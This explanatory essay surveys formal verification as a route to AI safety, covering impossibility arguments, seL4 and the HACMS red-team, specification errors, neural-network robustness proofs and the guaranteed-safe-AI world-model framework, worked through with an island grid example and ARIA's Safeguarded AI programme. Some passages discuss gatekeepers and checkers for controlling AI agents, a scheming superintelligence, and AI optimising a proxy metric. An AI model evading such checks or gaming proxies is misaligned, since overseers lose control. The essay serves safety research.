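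This argument is correct, but the difficulty comes entirely from the second half of the statement, the claim of high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that proof systems can't establish complexity beyond some limit, whatever the policy. Compliance alone may be trivial to prove. Suppose an agent may pay at most £500 and receives an invoice with a million random digits attached. The interaction is extremely complex, but a checker can confirm that a payment of £320 complies by comparing two numbers.

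Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This would follow only if certifying an interaction included certifying its complexity, which nobody needs. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead, but this would be impossible for any output whose compliance the proof system cannot prove.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broadest claim, concluding that verifiably safe AGI is structurally impossible. The paper counts a system as safe if the function it computes belongs to a set of acceptable functions, so one bad output on one possible input makes it unsafe. For fixed systems, the paper uses Rice's theorem and a related theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether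 a property holds across all possible finite machines. For systems that rewrite their own code, it proves that no algorithm can always decide in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after the next rewrite. A second AI that supervised the first would also rewrite itself and need its own supervisor.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that an AGI can rewrite itself without restriction. The paper classes any system that has stopped changing what it computes as narrow, so even a model that matched human experts in every field would be narrow if its developer had fixed its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that searching through all the states of a single fixed, finite system could in principle settle whether it is safe, though the search could take impossibly long.

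Companies also don't have to allow unrestricted rewriting. A firm could require a proof with every update and keep running the old version until a checker accepted the proof. The checker could be a small program that never changes, so the chain of supervisors would end there. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as sacrifices of speed or generality. These sacrifices could be large, and the firm would reject some safe updates. But a firm that accepted them would not be attempting anything the theorem rules out.

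The paper also proves that a checker that looks at a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, as every test does, can miss a violation outside that set. It then claims that any checker that finishes in finite time has this limit, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs without trying them one by one. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n because it equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even.

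Of the three papers, only the one by Panigrahy and Sharan has a record of peer review. It appears in the proceedings of the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing. The other two are preprints with no journal or conference listed. None of the three shows that proofs about a particular AI system are impossible. The practical obstacles are the resources proofs require, the assumptions they rest on, and the difficulty of saying what to prove.

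### A verified kernel and a hacked helicopter

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small kernel written in the programming language C, finished a proof that its code does what its specification requires on every input. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Each line of code therefore took 23 lines of proof and half a day's work. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler, took less work, about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

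If its assumptions hold, the seL4 proof rules out classes of fault such as writing past the end of a block of memory, which attackers have exploited for decades. The assumptions are mostly about what surrounds the C code. The processor must work as its manual describes, the start-up code and a few hundred lines written in machine instructions must be correct, and devices that can write to memory on their own must be controlled. The developers also had to assume at first that the compiler was correct, but they later extended the proof to the machine code for some processors.

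The hardware assumption can fail. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let a program read memory it wasn't allowed to access. A proof about a kernel's code can't rule out such a leak if the proof's description of the processor omits the flaw.

Software underneath the verified code can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with large numbers of unusual inputs. The tests exposed a memory fault in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the library had been written and proved correct. The proof about zlib didn't cover the runtime, which is supporting software that every Lean program needs. Testing complements proof because a test runs the whole system, including the parts that a proof assumes work correctly.

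The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used this combination in the 2010s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid engineers to rebuild the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, with verified components such as seL4. Professional hackers then attacked the vehicles. On the helicopter, they started with control of the computer partition that ran the camera but could not break out of it to reach the systems needed for flight.

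A proof about the small kernel was enough to contain the camera software, a much larger program that nobody had proved anything about. The same idea could work for AI, because proving that an agent can't reach a company's bank account doesn't require understanding the agent. But the proof holds only if nobody gives the agent a legitimate way to reach the account, and companies often buy agents in order to give them that kind of access.

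### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, few people could write such proofs. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world had the skills for work like seL4, and that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than proofs. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream.

Writing proofs suits AI unusually well because mistakes do little damage. If a language model writes an invalid step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. A company can use a model that is wrong nine times out of ten, as long as the checker is sound. Few other jobs have such a quick and reliable test of whether the work is right.

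A company called Theorem claims the largest saving in human effort. In its *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean. The company says this took people about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, a 350-fold saving. If the same saving applied to the million-line program, the work would fall from 2,300 person-years to between six and seven.

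That condition is far from certain to hold, because the figures are the company's own and the textbook was an unusually favourable case. Its statements already existed in a precise form, so the company could define a correct translation once and check every statement against that definition. Someone who wants to verify an ordinary business program has to work out what each part is supposed to do.

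Maintaining finished proofs is also one of the biggest costs, according to the software consultancy Tweag (2026), because a small change to a program can force changes in many proofs. But Tweag says language models can make these scattered edits. Writing verified code is still so expensive that companies rarely use it in production, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Yao, 2026).

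A more demanding trial, Signal Shot, is under way. It is a public project to verify the messaging service Signal's protocol and the code that implements it, with help from AI. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, is running it jointly with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Because Signal's code was written for real users rather than as a textbook example, the project should give a better idea of how much work a proof now takes.

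### Proving the wrong thing

When proofs become easy to produce, the specification becomes the main weakness, as in the example of the lift that carried its passengers into the fire. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, starts with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want to keep one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want every repeated number removed, which leaves 1, 3, 4. An AI system could write a program for either version and prove it correct, but still give the user the wrong one.

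Experts miss such errors too. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements that could break either rule. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

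Lahiri and colleagues found this error automatically. They check that the specification accepts examples of correct behaviour and rejects the same examples with altered outputs. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3, so a specification that also accepts an empty output is too weak. Across the evaluation, the method found three specifications that reviewers had labelled wrongly and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

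But somebody has to supply the correct examples. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, because only the user knows what they intended. Researchers have looked for ways to ask the user as little as possible. One tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ and asks the user which output they want. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and developers using the tool still misjudged about one program in six.

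The method also works only when users can recognize the right answer. Most people can identify the elements that two short lists share, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a rule for freezing bank accounts treats an unusual customer correctly. The cases a specification misses are also often ones its users have never considered.

### Proofs about neural networks

An ordinary program consists of instructions that a person can read, whereas a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers set by training. Researchers can still prove things about it, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. They most often prove local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For an image x₀ and a limit ε, the property is:

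for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x₀)

Here fᵢ(x) is the score the network gives label i, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If the network labels x₀ a stop sign, the property requires it to give the same label to every image in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε.

Testing can't establish this because there are too many cases to check. If each pixel in a small 784-pixel image may get one step lighter or darker, or stay the same, the image has 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, versions, and a proof has to cover them all at once.

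Most verification research deals with networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged (it is "on") and turns a negative number into zero (it is "off"). If an engineer knew which ReLUs were on and which were off, the rest of the network would be linear arithmetic. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with only 300 ReLUs each, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

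In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is quick to check whether a given input violates a property, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input quickly when one exists. Most computer scientists think there is no such method. As with Rice's theorem, the result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

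The leading tools use branch-and-bound. They first calculate a rough lower limit on how far the correct label's score stays above the others. If the limit is above zero, the proof is finished. Otherwise, they split the problem into smaller cases and calculate a tighter limit for each.

Consider a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1, whose lead is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each ReLU can be as large as 1, so the rough lower limit is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the property. But the second ReLU is zero when x is positive, and the first is zero when x is negative, so the lead is at least 0.5 in both cases. Here, one split into two cases completes the proof. A real network may need millions of splits, and the tool may run out of time before it proves or refutes the property.

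Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines branch-and-bound with fast calculations on graphics processors, won every year from 2021 to 2025. The networks have ranged from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. The questions have to be easy for networks as large as VGG-16. The largest openly released language models have around a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

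ACAS Xu is also easier to write specifications for than an image network, because it has just five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and each has a physical meaning. Engineers can specify something that matters to a pilot, for example that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Nobody can define an approaching aircraft in terms of pixels, so for image networks, researchers usually specify instead that small changes to particular pictures must not change the output.

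### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size because it uses only the network's outputs, not its internal workings. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. To classify an image, the method makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy and returns the label the network gives most often. If a label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn the result, because the noisy copies of the changed image would look much like those of the original.

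Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The result is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

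Suppose each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A guarantee with a radius of 1.16 covers switching one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1, which is a change of size 1, but it doesn't cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes all three values by 1 and so has size √3, or about 1.73.

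The probabilities come from sampling, so the guarantee is partly statistical. If the network gives the same label to all 688 noisy copies in a sample, the user can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99. Raising the bound to 0.9999 takes about 69,000 copies but increases the radius only from 1.16 to 1.86. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes images harder to recognise. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, so a company that uses the original network without the noise gets no guarantee.

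Neither branch-and-bound nor smoothing proves that a label is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness shows that it will make the same mistake on every similar image.

### The missing definition of harm

Small changes to pixels also rarely cause failures in practice. *Science of Safe AI* calls many of these threat models narrow and artificial, because real images change through rain, fog or someone altering the scene. With text, a small change to the input may be one that should change the answer. Adding a zero turns £100 into £1,000, and removing "not" reverses an instruction, so a payment agent that ignored such edits would be dangerous.

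Agents are even harder to specify. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes them as partially specified programs that interpret ambiguous requests and act in uncertain surroundings. It proposes analysing their instructions, plans and tools before deployment, as engineers analyse ordinary code. Such analysis could establish, for example, that an agent has no tool for deleting records. It would make the agent's behaviour easier to inspect and control, but the model that chooses its actions would still be probabilistic.

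So far, engineers have proved properties only of code or of a network's response to certain inputs. "Causes no harm" has no comparably precise definition. Suppose an AI purchasing agent lawfully cancels a contract to save its owner money, and the supplier goes bankrupt. A proof could show that the agent stayed within its budget and had permission to cancel. To prove that it did no harm, somebody would first have to define whose losses count, over what period and compared with what alternative. The proof would also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to develop such models.

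In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), their report, says that formal verification can give a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current models and methods don't allow strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The participants were more hopeful about proofs that the code AI writes, or the software that contains it, meets precise specifications.

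They also suggested turning some of what a network has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify, though their own example shows that this might not work for everything. A physicist who discovers a way to steer a rocket can usually write it down as a program, but she can't write down how she recognises her mother. Much of the work that firms now give to AI, such as judging whether a complaint is sincere or an invoice looks odd, is more like recognising a face than steering a rocket.

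## Whether proofs can cover an AI system's effects on the world

A proof that a purchasing agent keeps to its budget doesn't cover what happens to the agent's suppliers. Some researchers want proofs to reach that far. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the boldest case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence is to build it to provably satisfy human requirements. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said he meant that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible.

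The following year, a larger group that included both of them stated the idea more carefully. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects. It presents these approaches as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing. It is a position paper that sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

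### What goes in and what comes out

Checking outputs alone can confirm that a controller never orders a power station to shut down, but not that the lights stay on, because that also depends on the weather, the cables and the customers. So Dalrymple and colleagues add a world model, a specification and a verifier to the AI system. They treat the AI system as a policy π, a rule that uses everything the system has observed and done so far to assign probabilities to its next action.

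- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action. It gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI will observe. It gives a set because the modeller may not know the exact probabilities.
- The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and gives a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no customer loses power today.
- The verifier V takes the same policy and world model and calculates that number, or a range that contains it.

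The guarantee holds if V(π, m) falls within limits set in advance, say between 0.9999 and 1. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally help decide these limits. They also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to show that the network, or each action it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model.

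### An island's electricity

David Dalrymple's favourite application is the power grid. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) suggests requirements such as a minimum voltage or number of minutes of backup power.

An island has wind turbines, a 100 MWh battery, a diesel generator and a cable for selling spare power to the mainland. Every hour, an AI controller decides how much power to sell and how much diesel power to generate. The specification requires the battery to hold at least 20 MWh at the end of every hour, enough for a little over an hour of the heaviest demand.

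The engineers' world model is one equation and three ranges. The battery's next charge is its current charge plus wind and diesel power, minus demand and sales. In any hour the wind supplies between 5 and 15 MWh, the islanders use between 10 and 18 MWh, and the generator can produce up to 15 MWh. In the worst case, the battery loses 18 − 5 = 13 MWh before any diesel or sales. The verifier therefore approves an action only if

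charge − 13 + diesel − sales ≥ 20

With 40 MWh in the battery and the generator off, the controller may sell at most 7 MWh. With only 20 MWh left, it must generate at least 13 MWh from diesel and may sell only the excess. The generator can always produce 13 MWh, so a permitted action always exists. If the battery starts with at least 20 MWh and every action passes the check, the reserve always stays intact as long as wind and demand remain within the ranges.

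A real grid has thousands of variables, so the AI would have to supply a long proof with its plan. In Dalrymple's scheme, a separate program checks the proof before anyone deploys the AI. The operators then watch for signs that the grid no longer matches the model, because the guarantee holds only while it does. On the island, a heatwave that pushes demand to 19 MWh would break the guarantee, as would a diesel generator that doesn't start.

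### How good the model and the specification can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The last column gives examples for the invented island.

| Level | World model | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the battery's charge |
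| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people have made | Software that proposes equations for demand and must take the engineers' own equations seriously |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Engineers review every equation and range |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics | A proof that the battery equation follows from physical laws |
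| 5 | None; the requirement must hold in every possible world | "The controller never orders a sale above 7 MWh" |

Level 5 is the safest because no fact about the world could falsify the guarantee. But the guarantee can cover only what the controller does, not whether the power stays on. Dalrymple and colleagues put the models that engineers build by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars at level 4 or 5. That seems too high for cars, since nobody has derived the behaviour of other drivers from physics. A single system can also mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users.

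They rank specifications in the same way:

| Level | Specification | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The controller simply runs |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Residents score the controller every month |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | "Don't let the lights go out" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | The battery never falls below 20 MWh |
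| 4 | Formal rules in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | No power cuts for households that a network classes as vulnerable |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | A rule built from audited definitions of "outage" and "hospital" |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full definition of harm to the islanders |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | Also how much noise they would accept for cheaper power |

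The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees, because at those levels the verifier can bound either the probability of failure or how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked. The island's check would reach level 10, since a person can follow the whole proof. But a flawless proof doesn't make up for a poor world model. If the island's world model were an untested level 1 simulator, the guarantee would be worth very little.

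Most engineering specifications today are at level 3. Going higher requires a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one. They score each outcome from 0 to 1 and choose a default score for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose the purchasing agent lawfully cancels a contract and bankrupts the supplier, whose outcome scores 0.3 but would have scored 0.6 had the agent kept the contract. If the default is 0.5, the agent has harmed the supplier. If the default is 0.2 because suppliers in that trade often lose contracts, it hasn't. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but somebody has to choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition only a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to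 put it mildly".

An easily measured substitute for harm would become an unreliable measure of harm once a capable AI system started optimising for it, as in Christiano's example, where reported crime can fall without crime being prevented.

### When the world model is wrong

The paper also has a simple formula for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the policy is safe for n steps according to the model. The policy is then safe in the real world for all n steps with probability at least

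(1 − ε)ⁿ

An ε of 0.0001 means one error in 10,000 steps, which is a low error rate for most models. The guarantee still falls to about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. With hourly decisions, as on the island, 1,000 steps take six weeks and 10,000 take about 14 months. A controller that decided every minute would reach 10,000 steps in a week.

These are lower bounds, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Demand of 19 MWh, for example, does no harm if the battery is full. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if ε limits the risk at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only an average risk per step, the safe bound is 1 − nε, which is still 90% after 1,000 steps but zero after 10,000.

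The proof doesn't supply ε. To be 99% sure of a safe year, the island needs an ε of about 1 in 870,000 per hour. By the rule of three, showing this from records alone would take about 2.6 million hours, or 300 years, in which the model was always right. A thousand similar islands could collect those hours in under four months, though islands that share weather wouldn't provide independent evidence. A proof therefore moves much of the testing problem from the AI system to the world model. This can still be worthwhile, because wind and demand existed before the AI did and the island may have decades of records of them.

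Engineers can also reduce ε by widening the ranges in the model, which makes the controller more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period and verifying it again when the approval expires. Proofs that cover a shorter period are easier to find, but 90% guarantees for ten periods in a row multiply to a guarantee of about 35% for the whole time. The overall risk falls only if people find and correct errors in the model between periods.

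### People, firms and other AI systems

The island's model could be short because wind and batteries don't react to the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to build accurate enough models by hand when an AI system deals directly with human users or the world economy. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise modellers to assume that distribution shift will occur. So the proposal is weakest in the setting where firms are integrating AI. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three ways to deal with this.

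A language model might write the world models that these proofs need as programs that people can read and audit, or a machine-learning system might infer them from data. The main difficulty is accuracy, because many learning methods give confident wrong answers in situations unlike their training data. An economy full of new AI agents is such a situation, and there is no data on one yet.

The world model can also include its own uncertainty. The modeller keeps every theory that fits the data and gives each a weight. Suppose that, based on the island's records, a theory in which demand follows the weather gets 99% of the weight. The other 1% goes to a theory in which the islanders' car-charging agents all switch on when electricity is cheap. If a plan is safe under the first theory but fails half the time under the second, its risk is 0.5%, and a verifier with a limit of 0.1% would reject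 it. This works only if a person or program has thought of the second theory. Calculating exact weights for all possible theories would take far too much computing, so any real system would use approximations.

The paper suggests not predicting human behaviour at all, because an accurate model of a person would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and probably too complex to audit. The modeller can instead specify a set of things people might do, without probabilities, and require the verifier to prove safety for every one of them. The island's range for demand is one such set.

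Allowing for a larger set of possible behaviours makes a guarantee safer but harder to prove. If the charging agents could push demand to 30 MWh, the battery would lose 25 MWh in the worst hour and the generator could replace only 15. Even with a full battery and no sales, the guarantee would last eight hours rather than indefinitely. The island could solve this by buying a bigger generator, but a bank has no such remedy. If all its depositors might withdraw their money at once, a bank that lends can never get the guarantee. It may get one if the modeller assumes that depositors withdraw at most 10% a day, but that assumption excludes the scenario the Bank of England is worried about, in which AI agents cause a bank run.

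Proofs about separate systems can also rest on conflicting assumptions. For example, two neighbouring islands might each replace their generator with an 8 MWh model because each counts on 5 MWh from the other in an emergency. Each has a valid proof that it can meet demand if the other helps. But on a windless night of high demand, both need 13 MWh and neither has any to spare. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss splitting a large proof into smaller ones, with a contract that states what each part may expect from the others. An engineer with both islands' contracts would spot the conflict. But nobody holds the contracts for a whole economy, and most firms have never written down what they expect from each other's software.

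The paper gives two general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI system can carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, and if it is, people could build accurate models too. This reply is somewhat persuasive about the risk from a scheming superintelligence, but much less so about accidents like the flash crash of 2010, which happened without any program planning it or needing to predict it.

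The other reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can dispute an assumption that demand never exceeds 18 MWh if it is written down, but not if it exists only in a network's training data. This is a good reason to write world models, though being explicit doesn't make them more accurate.

### Proofs about symbols and landings on Mars

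The most basic objection is that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and the world may not match them. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to look for faults in its software. Their results didn't cover the parachute, the Martian wind or a transistor that might fail during the descent. Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed. If software caused a fifth of those failures, perfect software would reduce the risk of failure from 50% to about 40%. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods on parts of their software, but they still can't prove that a car won't crash.

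Even people who are deeply worried about AI share this doubt. If Anyone Builds It is the website of a book that warns against building superintelligence. Its page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* rejects the demand for a proof, arguing that one probably isn't possible even in principle because people may be wrong about how the world works.

Defenders answer that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, rather than verifying the world as they find it, and that the physics of ordinary machines is well understood. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade. The example supports the use of models more than it supports proof, because engineers made bridges safe with calculations, generous margins and inspections, and could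 not prove that a particular bridge would stand.

A related objection is that the most feared dangers are the hardest to model. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA-making machines that would provably never produce anything harmful. Predicting what an unfamiliar virus does to a person would require knowing how it interacts with human cells, tissues and immune systems. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one extremely simple bacterial cell. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds told other AI safety researchers in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the proposal assumed something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

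Even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough for a proof without data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Collecting such facts is slow. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and it took up 1.4 petabytes.

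Many proofs about a system don't require simulating it. If nobody pushes a child's swing, its energy can't increase, so we can prove a limit on how high it will go without calculating its path. The proof needs only an upper limit on the energy at the start. Similarly, a transfer in a payment system moves money between accounts without changing the total. A proof could therefore show that no sequence of transfers by AI agents creates money, but not that every account holder will avoid bankruptcy, because no conserved quantity prevents it.

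### Narrow claims

The better reply to all these objections is to make narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues list several examples of guarantees that need no elaborate world model: a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA machine that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set date. Checking a DNA order against a list of forbidden sequences is an ordinary computing task, and engineers could prove that the software never lets a listed sequence through.

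Such a proof doesn't cover a pathogen that isn't on the list or one that somebody has altered just enough to avoid a match. The login proof doesn't cover a stolen password. Both proofs would still be valuable because they would force an attacker to find a harder route.

People disagree partly because they move between broad and narrow claims. The same paper that offers the list of forbidden pathogens also describes an AI system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The objections about biology apply fully to this broader proposal but hardly at all to the list. Narrow examples like the list don't answer objections to the broad claim, though critics who attack only that claim overlook useful work.

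A customer who receives a proof must also know that it describes the system they are using. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs with very little trust, as inspectors check compliance with nuclear treaties. But a correct proof about one chip design gives no protection if the factory built a different one, and a firm that uses an AI model over the internet can't see which model it is getting. Inspectors would have to examine the equipment as well as the mathematics, and repeat their inspections over time.

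### Whether verified AI can compete

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs with random inputs, and Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for comments on their paper. He supports formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods, but objects to three reasons people give for relying on it.

Researchers could try to verify the AI model itself, but Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. Proofs that treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would also be irrelevant, because rounding causes real faults. Guaranteed safe AI avoids much of this difficulty by checking the AI's actions instead of its network.

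He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. The error formula supports his first point, because its result depends on an ε that the proof can't provide. But modeling the world and asking what could go wrong overlap more than he allows, since an engineer who has to write down the highest possible demand will soon ask what might push it higher.

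Finally, he argues against the hope that companies will use verified software written by AI instead of general-purpose AI. He expects machine learning to stay ahead at the tasks it does best, so companies would keep using it for those. He also thinks AI built only as a tool wouldn't remain one for long, because anyone can ask it which action would be best and write a few lines of code to carry out each answer.

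The island example shows the commercial pressure. When the battery holds 40 MWh, the verifier blocks a sale of 8 MWh, although the worst case seldom happens. A competitor without a verifier would make that sale and earn more on most nights, so the cautious firm loses in a market where nobody demands a proof.

Electricity may be different, because grid operators demand evidence before they buy. *ARIA SAGEflex*, from the Oxford research group PSAL, reports that the lack of safety guarantees keeps operators from using AI agents to coordinate car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. According to Dalrymple, balancing supply and demand costs Britain more than £3 billion a year, partly because operators don't know how close they are to a blackout and keep extra plants ready. Because a verified AI controller would mainly compete with these cautious human operators, it could be much more cautious than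 an unrestricted AI and still save money.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, was the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) listed grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as possible demonstrations. Successful demonstrations were meant to persuade scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees was workable. The programme centred on what ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) called a gatekeeper, an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular use. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to have a scalable proof of concept in one field by the end of the programme.

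The plan included £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part of the plan shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that AI companies would soon produce most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

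ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's description of the programme, attributes the decision to rapid progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose owners use it. If attackers can get powerful AI without a gatekeeper, a country also has to strengthen whatever they might attack.

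Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

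The thesis also claims less about what mathematics can prove. Ammann writes that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She proposes neural certificates instead. One neural network would search for a quantity whose steady fall shows that the grid is stable, and a small, trusted program would check it. As a simple example, suppose a grid's frequency is x hertz away from its target and the controller at least halves the gap every second. Then x² falls to a quarter or less of its value each second, so the gap must shrink towards zero. The checker only has to confirm that x² falls this way from every possible starting point, without tracing what the grid does over hours. The result would still hold only for a model of the grid.

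Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify the consistency of economic, climate and disease models instead of their correctness. A consistent model doesn't contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about the world, as a model in which depositors never panic would be. This concession matters to anyone hoping to prove that AI in the economy will do no harm, because the guarantee they want depends on the model being right.

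Ammann's list of unsolved problems also includes showing that a proof applies to the system in question. Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people must still check.

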